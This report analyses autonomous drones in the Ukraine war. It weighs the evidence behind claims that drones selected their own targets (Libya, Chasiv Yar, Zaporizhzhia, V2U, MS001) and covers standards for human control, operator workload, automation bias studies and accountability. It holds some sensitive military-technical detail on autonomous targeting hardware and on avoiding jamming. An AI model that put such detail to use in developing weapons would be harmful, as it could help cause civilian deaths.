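Group control was in regular use by late 2026. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates a route for each drone. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, to double its cargo deliveries within a month, though it doesn't separate the software's effect from that of any extra drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Lasar's Group has put a raid by five bomber drones under a single operator to save manpower. The drones don't have to choose targets or cooperate much in either example.

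Auterion's farm demonstration went a little further. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), the operator marked all the targets in the lead drone's picture, so the drones shared the operator's choices and selected no targets themselves.

Cooperating groups have also seen combat, on a small scale. With Styx, an operator sets the mission and the target area, and the drones can divide reconnaissance and strike roles, change routes and react to losses. Fink and Westlake describe software that works out which drone is best placed to continue, given its location, payload and chance of survival, while the operator confirms the target. They report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Most of these were probably flown by single drones, because by mid-2025 Swarmer's drones had worked as a group in a little over a hundred missions. According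 to Veselov, coordinated groups consist of three, eight or even 25 drones. This is clear progress since March 2025, when CSIS found only small experiments, but groups are still far from including hundreds of drones.

Coordination between different makers' drones remains experimental. In June 2026, the American company Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had directed two very different types of aircraft in Oklahoma, its own V-BAT and a fast strike drone called Hornet. According to InternetUA's report of the company's account, the software received a general plan before take-off, then changed routes and reassigned targets in flight without human intervention. In the same account, the V-BAT passed updated tasks and coordinates from the ground station to the Hornets. The test may therefore show only that the software can redistribute targets supplied by people, a much more limited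 ability than finding targets itself.

Russia's progress is harder to judge. Kronshtadt planned a large drone that would command up to ten smaller ones, but in 2023 it turned to another manufacturer for help with the software, and a year later it was still showing only a new airframe. The V2U offers stronger evidence of progress. Ukrainian observers have seen six or seven fly together at different heights, scatter when air defences hit one, and regroup. Bondar infers from the distinctive markings on their wings that they may recognise one another by camera, without any radio signal to jam. Groups that flew while the drones still carried modems could also have coordinated over the phone network.

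Sharing information can reduce recognition errors or spread them, depending on the rule for combining reports. For example, five drones might look at the same tractor, each with a detector that finds 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of other objects. If one report is enough for an attack, the chance of a false alarm rises from 2 percent to almost 10 percent. If three of the five must agree, it falls below one in 10,000, and the group still finds 99 percent of real targets. These figures assume that the drones make mistakes independently. Drones that have identical software and approach from the same side may make the same mistakes, so five votes may be little more reliable than one. Different viewing angles, sensors or detection programs would make the votes more independent. The drones also need working links to vote, so the designer has to decide whether a drone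 that has lost contact with the others may attack on its own report.

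## Reported cases of drones choosing their own targets

A drone that attacks without a data link may have chosen its own target, or it may be attacking one that a planner chose before launch. Both attacks would look the same from the ground, so to show that software chose the target, an investigator has to rule out a pilot, a set of stored coordinates and a stored picture of one particular object. The best-known cases, from Libya in 2020 to southern Ukraine in 2026, differ greatly in how far anyone has done this.

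### Libya in 2020

The first case to attract wide attention appeared in a March 2021 report by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya. The case concerned Turkish-made attack drones in the Libyan civil war, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that works as a loitering munition. Few people noticed the passage until New Scientist covered it about two months later. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) quotes the panel as saying that the drones could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

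The first phrase also fits a drone that finishes its attack after a pilot's lock-on, and one that flies to fixed coordinates. Only the word "find" implies a search after launch, and the panel used it to describe the weapon's capability, not an observed attack. Newshub adds that the report leaves it unclear whether these drones killed anyone. A wreck wouldn't show whether the drone had selected its own target, because a Kargu-2 can also attack under an operator's control. The Libyan case is evidence that such a weapon may have reached a battlefield by 2020, but not that it selected a target there.

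### The test near Chasiv Yar

A more specific claim became public on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker who is building the battery of 64 interceptors, told New Scientist that Ukraine had once sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the interview. The drones had no connection to their crew and sent back no video. The Ukrainians later surveyed the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

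If the account is accurate, software searched for, selected and attacked people while nobody could watch or intervene. This is the most direct claim among the cases here that a machine chose to kill someone. But the claim comes from one person, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest, because he makes autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. On the other hand, an invented account would probably have claimed more success. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones that "we know everything will be dead", yet if each reported loss took one drone, seven of the ten are unaccounted for.

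Tom's Hardware does not say whether Kokhanovskyy was present. Even someone at the launch site could not have seen the attacks, because there was no video. The deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones filmed afterwards, and this is the weakest part of the account. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers and destroying lorries around Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town, so a picture of two bodies and a burnt lorry doesn't show which weapon hit them. To establish that, the unit would need footage of the same spot from shortly before the launch, and a record of everything else it fired there before the piloted drones filmed the result.

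The date is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware puts the test in 2024, and Small Wars Journal puts it around the middle of that year. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also places it about two years before June 2026, but during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. That counteroffensive took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar, so either the year or the setting is wrong. It is also unclear who supplied the drones. Tom's Hardware calls Kokhanovskyy a drone maker and technology supplier, so Kokhanovskyy's company may have built the ten quadcopters, provided their software or had no part in the test. An investigator would need these details to match the story to a unit's records.

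According to Tom's Hardware, the test was a one-off. An academic who commented on it for New Scientist concluded that it must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That could explain why the Ukrainians didn't repeat the test, but they may also have stopped because of the official ban or the cost, or they may have repeated it in secret.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood aircraft that Russian volunteers first built in garages.

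The fullest account is the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They believe that people sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had already warned of such a drone. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) recounts that he first reported an attack by a Molniya that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, and said that its navigation, target search and attack might become fully autonomous in the near future. On 3 July, three days before the fatal strike, he posted a photograph on Facebook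 and wrote that Russia had begun to use the "AI-enabled autonomous version" en masse in Zaporizhzhia, but a photograph of the aircraft cannot show what its software does.

The autonomous Molniyas described as being used "en masse" probably numbered a handful a day at most, since Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) puts Russia's launches of all Molniyas in the Zaporizhzhia direction at up to ten a day. The same article reports the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya, which Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional military administration, announced soon after the strike.

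Beskrestnov is also the main source for much of the other reporting on Russia's AI drones, so several articles that agree may all rest on his judgement. The Times report adds more evidence because its reporters saw wreckage themselves and interviewed people who had taken it apart.

### What each piece of evidence proves

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, lists the investigators' reasons for believing that the drones were fully autonomous. Most of these reasons show that there was no pilot, and only one directly concerns who chose the target.

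| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | No pilot could steer the drone by radio | A cable, or coordinates set before launch |
| Radio silence from a group of about six | None of the drones was sending video to a pilot | Whether they could receive commands |
| Jetson Orin computer | Enough computing power to recognise objects | What software it ran |
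| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by comparing them with its camera view | How it chose its target |
| Code with types of target | The software could recognise objects such as propane tanks | Whether it picked among several |
| Crash into a wall | The approach failed | Where the drone would have gone next |

The missing antennas and radio silence together make a radio pilot very unlikely. A silent drone could still be listening for commands, since a receiver need not transmit, but it can't receive them by radio without an antenna. This evidence wouldn't rule out a pilot using a fibre-optic cable, and Euromaidan Press relays a warning from Beskrestnov that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. The wreckage of that version would contain a cable and an optical connector, and Kramer mentions neither when describing the drones from Zaporizhzhia.

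The Jetson Orin is a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its maker, Nvidia, confirmed from the reporters' photographs that this was the module in the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar told the Times that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is weak evidence of what any one drone did, because the same computer can run many kinds of software. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile.

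According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Russia uses a scene-matching module called Susanin on other Molniyas and on jet-powered drones, and it can run on a computer in the class of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist board. The study describes the Jetson Orin as suited to the more demanding task of detecting and classifying targets. A developer who only wanted a Molniya to follow the terrain could have used the cheaper board. The Jetson therefore suggests that this drone was also meant to recognise objects, unless the developer simply had a supply of Jetsons.

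The terrain images add little to this, because a drone flying to one fixed point would carry the same images. People must have loaded pictures of the route to the petrol station, which supports the view that they chose the station.

Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer was not encrypted, so they could read in its code which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. On a piloted drone, such software might only draw boxes on the pilot's screen. But the Zaporizhzhia drones had no pilot, and propane tanks are an odd landmark for navigation, so the software most likely steered the attack. The code and the missing antennas together are much stronger evidence than either would be alone.

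The published accounts don't establish whether the drone chose the tank itself. A planner may have picked that particular tank beforehand, and the recognition software may only have corrected the drone's aim during the final approach. The same code could do either job, depending on whether the drone had to find the tank at a stored position or could attack any tank it saw.

The public also cannot check the code, which is known only from the descriptions of officials whose country is at war with the drone's maker. The Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, which had failed to explode, but as Meduza points out, their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials say the readable computer came from the Zaporizhzhia attack. If it came from another drone in the group, the conclusion about the fatal one depends on both having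 had the same software, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed assumption about drones that Russia launched together.

The drone crashed into a wall, and its point of impact does not show whether it was choosing its own target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates could have hit the same wall. If it had turned towards a tank and hit it, investigators could have compared the hit with the code, and that could have been the simplest evidence.

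According to the investigators, the software was there to choose a propane tank, and nothing suggests that it chose the three people who died. They died because the drone couldn't steer round a building in a city. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to the Times as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description is less sinister than the "Terminator" comparison that the city's air-defence commander made in the same article, but the drone is no less dangerous to people near a petrol station.

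If the investigators are right, the drone navigated, recognised and approached the target by itself, but people had helped select the target by choosing the petrol station beforehand. The drone might even count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, since an operator may select a "specific target group" and the tanks at one station could count as one. It would be autonomous under Lundgren and Wood's base definition, which has no exception for groups. Either way, it had far less freedom than a drone that searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles.

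Local air-defence officials say Russia has also sent these drones against military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that it is unclear why Russia picked such targets for its tests. Petrol stations may be convenient test targets because their tanks and pumps look much alike from one station to the next and don't move.

### Russia's V2U and MS001

Ukrainian investigators have also recovered examples of the V2U, the Russian drone whose later versions have no modem. In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The missing modem and the onboard computer show only that the drone could act without a person's permission. Reports that it selected targets independently are stronger evidence only if they describe behaviour that stored coordinates don't explain, such as turning to follow a lorry that has driven off.

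Claims that the V2U selects its own targets go back to spring 2025. That June, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone, apparently the V2U, that flew in groups with differently coloured wings. It carried a 3 kg warhead up to 80 km and had a Jetson module, a laser rangefinder and a drive of more than 100 GB. It reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered that summer had modems, so the autumn ones, which had none, are better evidence of autonomous targeting.

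In May 2026 Russian forces used V2Us to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), a report on an interview with Beskrestnov. Ukraine says the first tests of autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia took place that same month. The targets in the two cities were similar, which may mean the drones shared a test programme or training data. But pilots and planners can also choose petrol stations, so an attack on one is not by itself evidence that AI selected the target.

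Bondar's paper says that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Four months later, Bondar told the Times that the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The two statements are compatible if the earlier casualties were only injuries, or if nobody had traced any earlier death to a particular drone.

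The evidence on the MS001, a version of the Shahed long-range attack drone, is much thinner. Alexandrova (2025) reports a claim by Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov that Russia was field-testing it with a thermal camera and a Jetson Orin module, and that it could identify targets without preset coordinates. Analysts quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* interpreted the same module in a Shahed more modestly, as terminal guidance like the seeker in a missile's nose.

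Later statements support the more modest reading of Klochkov's claim. In July 2026, about a year after he made it, Beskrestnov told Radio NV that the full automation of Shaheds with AI was "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Gwara Media reported a similar forecast in September. An adviser who follows Russian drones closely would be unlikely to describe full automation as still to come if Shaheds had been choosing their own targets since 2025.

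In late November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN reported, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that Russia now had drones and cruise missiles that could search for and choose their own targets. This would be a significant step for weapons with such long ranges. But the claim is about capability, and it would take evidence from a particular attack to show that one of these weapons had chosen its own target.

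### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had also tested AI systems that select targets independently. According to Meduza, Ukrainian forces are testing them in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and nobody has reported any deaths from these attacks.

The public evidence for the tests is Fedorov's statement. It deserves more weight than a manufacturer's claim because Fedorov had overseen the armed forces and the disclosure fits poorly with Ukraine's official position. It also makes Kokhanovskyy's story somewhat more plausible, since it shows that Ukraine has been willing to try machine target selection in the field. But it doesn't establish what the drones attacked, what limits people had set or how often the software chose wrongly. The absence of reported deaths is weak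 reassurance because Ukrainian observers can't visit strike sites in territory that Russia controls.

Fedorov seems to regard the tests as an early step. In the same interview, he called systems that attack independently the next stage of military development, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. One practical advantage of testing in Crimea is that the drones are unlikely to encounter Ukrainian troops there, though they could still encounter civilians.

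An older Ukrainian claim concerns GOGOL-M, a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km. In May 2025 its developer announced its first autonomous missions. Three days later Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, said that a new mothership, apparently the same one, could find, identify and strike targets by itself, including aircraft and air defences. The Institute for the Study of War judged that it was unclear how autonomous the drone was. Planners can also pick an aircraft parked at a known base in advance, so a successful strike on one would not show that the drone had chosen the target.

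### What has changed since 2025

In March 2025 CSIS described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Three months later the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones "at scale". That finding leaves open smaller-scale use, and the same paper includes a report of Russian drones that chose their own targets. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups, or 900 to 1,500 a month. Either the tests were already large or, more likely, many of the drones were less autonomous than the reports suggested.

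The Chasiv Yar test, if it happened, also took place before both assessments. Both would still have been accurate about what was normal at the front, but researchers who relied on interviews and published footage could easily have missed an isolated trial with no video.

The evidence has clearly changed since early 2025, but it is less clear how much the use of drones in combat has. At that time, outsiders had little beyond descriptions of what drones were supposed to do. Since then, Ukraine has recovered V2U drones that no operator could have contacted, its officials have described target-recognition code from a Molniya drone, and a former minister has acknowledged Ukrainian tests. Bondar wrote both the 2025 CSIS study and the 2026 paper, so the change from "aspiration" to "likely" is one analyst's revision in response to new findings. Bondar still describes the result as "functional independence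 at the tactical edge", which is well short of autonomy across a whole military operation.

On this evidence, software has very probably made the final choice of which object to attack in the war in Ukraine, most likely on Russian drones. The evidence that software has chosen to attack a person is much weaker. In the cases above, only Kokhanovskyy directly claims that this has happened, and no published footage, wreckage or software supports the claim.

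### Evidence that would settle a future case

A convincing case that a drone chose its own target would rule out every other way it could have reached that target. Some of these are easy to rule out by examining the wreck, but ruling out others requires data from the drone's computer.

| Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A pilot steered by radio | No antenna, modem or receiver anywhere in the electronics |
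| A pilot steered by cable | No spool or optical connector in the wreck, and no fibre along the route |
| The drone flew to a stored point | A mission file with a search area but no final aim point |
| The drone looked for one object that a planner had chosen | A target file that names a type of object, without a position or picture of a particular one |
| A pilot locked on before losing contact | A log in which the lock-on comes from the recognition software, with no command from outside |

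A drone's log would be the most useful evidence. If it recorded the objects the software detected, their confidence scores and the moment of lock-on, an investigator could trace how the drone selected its target. It might show, for example, that the drone detected three vehicles and attacked the one with the highest score. Many cheap drones may not keep such a log, and an explosion can destroy it if they do. Investigators can therefore learn more from drones that fail to explode than from those that kill people, but an unexploded drone shows only what its own software would have done.

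Without a log, the target can provide evidence of whether the drone chose it. A strike on a propane tank can't show whether stored coordinates or recognition software guided the drone, because both would lead it to the same place. But no planner could have stored the position of a lorry that arrived after launch. Witness accounts or security footage of a drone with no link to an operator turning to follow such a lorry would be hard to explain without machine selection, and would be better evidence than any photograph of a circuit board.

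Investigators also have to link the computer to the attack by photographing the wreckage where it fell, recording serial numbers and keeping track of everyone who handles it. In Zaporizhzhia, publishing this record for the fatal drone would show which aircraft the readable computer came from. Investigators could then give a copy of the computer's memory to a laboratory outside Ukraine. The laboratory could run the software on pictures of the petrol station and see whether it picks a tank when the stored position is missing or wrong. If it does, it is much less likely that a planner had chosen one particular tank.

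Different evidence is needed when a military reports its own attack, as with Chasiv Yar. The attacker has the software and mission settings and can show them to an outside examiner without waiting for a wreck. It may lack proof of the result, which a reconnaissance drone would supply by filming the area before, during and after the attack, even without a link to the attacking drones.

The public record will probably remain uneven. Most of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from wreckage that Ukraine has examined and chosen to show to reporters. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software, so a Russian laboratory that recovered one of their drones might learn less, and outsiders would have good reason to doubt what it published. Russian developers could also encrypt their software, and they have already begun to protect the hardware. According to Beskrestnov, the Molniya that Ukraine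 shot down over Zaporizhzhia carried a separate circuit that sets off the explosive when somebody opens the top cover.

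## How much control humans keep at each stage

The pilot of a manually flown drone can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact. A commander who sends out a drone to search for targets on its own makes the last human decision before take-off. Drones with terminal guidance fall between these extremes, as do supervised drones, which select targets themselves but which a human can stop.

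### Four arrangements compared

The table describes one mission, an attack on military lorries on a road behind the front. It assumes that every drone has a working data link except the one that searches alone.

| Stage | Piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Supervised drone | Drone searching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Knows where lorries were last seen. Decides whether to send a drone. Can change everything. | Same as piloted | Knows what reports say about the road. Sets the area, time and target types. Can change everything. | Same as supervised |
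| Search | Sees live video. Decides where to look. Can turn back. | Same as piloted | Sees video, often from several drones. Decides whether to step in. Can move or recall them. | Knows only the plan. Decides nothing. Can change nothing. |
| Selection | Sees the lorry. Chooses it. Can pick another or none. | Same as piloted | Sees what the software chose. Decides whether to object. Can stop the attack if there is time. | Knows only the plan. Decides nothing. Can change nothing. |
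| Final approach | Sees the target. Steers. Can break off. | Sees the target. Decides whether to let the attack go on. Can adjust or abort if the module allows it. | Sees the target. Decides whether to let the attack go on. Can abort. | Knows only the plan. Decides nothing. Can change nothing. |
| Afterwards | Has video up to impact, and more if a second drone is watching. Decides whether to attack again. Can change later missions. | Same as piloted | Also has a record of what the software chose. Decides whether to continue. Can change the settings. | Knows only what another drone films. Decides whether to launch more. Can change the settings. |

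Terminal guidance takes away little of the pilot's control over which target the drone attacks, because the pilot's role is the same as on a manually flown drone until lock-on. Operators lose more control with a supervised drone, because the software chooses the targets and they can only object to its choices. They may not see a target until the software has already picked it.

The person who launches a drone to search alone sets the same limits as a supervisor does, but can't correct them after launch. Jamming can also cut a supervised drone off from its supervisor, so a commander should approve its mission as if nobody will be watching, unless the drone stops selecting targets when it loses its link.

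### Three standards for human control

Campaigners and many academics want weapons to remain under meaningful human control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that most definitions share. Operators need training and clear information about the weapon and its surroundings. They need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon must behave predictably and reliably, and someone must be accountable for it from design to retirement. The paper sums this up as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. A piloted drone can easily meet that standard, and a supervised one can if its operator has time to understand the picture, but a drone searching alone can't.

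A US Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launch, so the phrase doesn't rule out a drone without a data link.

This flexibility is meant to allow for differences in how much time there is to decide. A ship's gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a drone circling above a town usually has time to wait for an operator's answer. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal, finds the phrase particularly ambiguous where jamming is heavy, and wants the Pentagon to specify when people may leave the loop. A Senate defence bill would apply the same phrase to attacks planned with AI but, according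 to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, doesn't specify what the judgement would look like either.

Hepworth and colleagues propose a third standard, meaningful human command, based on mission command, the way Western armies direct people. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. A machine would act within its commander's intent in the same way, without constant supervision, which they argue gives an enemy more to jam and cancels much of the speed that autonomy offers. Testing, certification, training and the chain of command would provide much of the assurance that otherwise depends on an operator's ability to intervene. A drone searching alone could meet this standard if its limits were clear and it had been shown to stay within them.

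In a fictional rescue used as a worked example, a commander puts a wounded soldier on a robotic ground vehicle and instructs it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when it is already partly complete.

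That freedom is sensible in a rescue, but an attack drone that had it might leave its permitted area because the lorries it was meant to stop had turned off the road. A commander who approves the detour afterwards can't undo a strike. Meaningful human command of weapons therefore needs some limits that the machine may never cross, even to serve the commander's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines.

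Diplomats have been moving towards a mix of these ideas. Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### One operator and too many requests

Any standard that relies on supervision depends on how much one person can supervise. In an example with invented figures, several drones search by themselves and need one operator's approval before each attack. Each drone sends a request every two minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to study the picture, check the map and answer.

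| Drones | Work arriving every 120 seconds | Time the operator can spend on each request |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 120 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 200 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 400 seconds | 6 seconds |

If each drone sends one request every two minutes and the operator takes 20 seconds to answer each one, six drones take up all of the operator's time. With ten drones, four requests go unanswered every two minutes, so 20 are waiting after ten minutes. Clearing them would take almost seven minutes, in which a lorry doing 60 km/h travels more than 6 km.

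Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle. According to *FleetScape* (2026), researchers estimate it from how long a robot can work between interactions and how long each interaction takes. The paper also notes that many control stations scatter information across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps, which makes it hard to keep a coherent picture of the whole group.

Even six drones per operator is optimistic, because requests come in bunches, for instance when several drones reach the same convoy, and the operator has to remember what each drone was doing. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, adding waiting times to a simulation cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 percent, mainly because of delays when operators lost track of the situation. The number fell by 36 percent even in a highly automated system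 whose operators dealt only with exceptions. A 67 percent cut would reduce the six drones to about two, and a 36 percent cut would reduce them to about four.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) explains that the number of drones one person can manage varies widely with the work, the controls and the drones' behaviour. Workload can also jump when drones fail or new ones join. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), which reports on a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person completed missions with 100 robots of different types, though the estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. A person can complete a mission without examining every target, so this result is better evidence that one person can direct 100 drones than that one person can approve their attacks.

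An operator who has to keep up with ten drones can skip the map check, approve several requests together or answer only the urgent ones. The commander can also change the rule so that drones attack unless the operator objects. An unanswered request then leads to an attack that nobody has checked, whereas under the approval rule it leads to no attack. With ten drones and 20-second checks, 40 percent of the attacks would go ahead unchecked.

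### Whether operators catch the software's mistakes

A quick check is useful only if the operator is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's suggestions, can lead a person to act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from an accompanying drone might not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI.

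The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played a simulated drone mission. They saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

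In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54 percent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. They were less willing to reverse an answer if they had first identified the people as civilians, so the prospect of killing made them somewhat more careful.

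Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much less deference. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

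Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gave rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. West Point's training may explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included cases where the advice matched the first answer, so participants who were already right were counted as rejecting it.

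The two experiments' results probably differ so much because the people at West Point could check the advice against the picture, while those in the drone simulation had only their memory. An operator who sees a tank clearly can check the software's label, but one who sees a smudge seven pixels wide has little to check it against and is more likely to defer. In the earlier example of a detector that made 20 false reports, an operator who wrongly approved 8 percent would let through one or two, while one who approved 58 percent would let through about twelve.

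Real operators may do worse than the participants, who gave their own answer before they saw the advice, because a drone operator often sees the software's box around a target first. Neither experiment measured how often people fail to act when nothing prompts them, which is the main danger when a drone attacks unless someone objects. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so better software doesn't necessarily help.

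*Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, offers some evidence of healthy distrust. Participants often questioned a robot's moral advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a person who distrusts a computer's morals may still believe it when it labels an object as a tank.

Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that make people verify the software's output themselves. For example, a control station could hide the software's label until the operator has entered one, or insert known false targets to measure how often the operator approves them. Both checks take time, so each operator could supervise fewer drones.

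### Limits set before launch

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the most important control comes before launch. Some anti-radar and anti-ship missiles already select targets within preset limits, as do some anti-tank weapons, according to Wood and colleagues. Artillery crews can't recall a shell after firing it, and they often never see the target. On this view, a commander makes the most important decision by restricting a drone to armoured vehicles on one road for 20 minutes. The commander may also have consulted maps and legal advice, which an operator with 12 seconds per request can't do.

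Critics reply that the commander doesn't know which vehicle the drone will attack, or who will be inside or beside it. An artillery crew at least knows where the shell should land. An anti-radar missile homes in on a signal that few civilian objects emit, whereas a camera over a road also picks up buses, tractors and ambulances. Critics can also point to anti-personnel landmines, which fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and which most states have banned, largely because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

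How much control the limits give an operator depends on how well the operator can predict what the drone will meet within them. Suppose that ten civilian vehicles use the road during a 20-minute window, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each for a military one. If no real target appears first, the drone has an 18 percent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. With the same software and permitted target type, a six-hour window with 180 civilian vehicles raises that chance to 97 percent.

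Setting limits in advance therefore gives a commander control over how much risk an attack creates. The commander can make that risk very small by confining the drone to an empty area for a short time. But nobody judges the particular attack, so nobody can take account of a bus that arrives after the limits are set or a soldier who surrenders.

### Responsibility and the records behind it

When a drone kills the wrong person, the commander, operator, developer and state may all have contributed. Mako writes that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but that it is less clear who is accountable when a machine selects the target. Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions lead to every deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They are right that someone decided to launch the drone, but knowing who made each decision isn't enough to tell who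 decided badly.

| Who | What they decide | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The area, time, target types and acceptable risk | The mission order, with the intelligence behind it and its date |
| Operator | Whether to launch, approve or stop an attack | The pictures shown, the time spent on each, every command and the number of requests waiting |
| Developer | The training data, the recommended threshold and the warnings given to users | The software version, test results and reports of known faults |
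| State | Which weapons to allow, how to train crews and how many drones each person supervises | Legal reviews, rules for use, training records and staffing decisions |

Suppose a supervised drone hits a tractor and kills the driver. The commander had chosen a plausible area, and the developer had disclosed the rate of false alarms. The operator was supervising ten drones, the number the defence ministry had approved, and had 12 seconds to look. The operator's mistake is the easiest to find, because the log contains the operator's name and command. But the ministry's staffing decision made such a mistake likely, and an investigator could miss that without a record of the workload.

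Lavender, an Israeli database, ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat and recommends some as targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports that its operators had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong, and its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted for an attack. If so, those commanders bear much of the responsibility for mistaken strikes.

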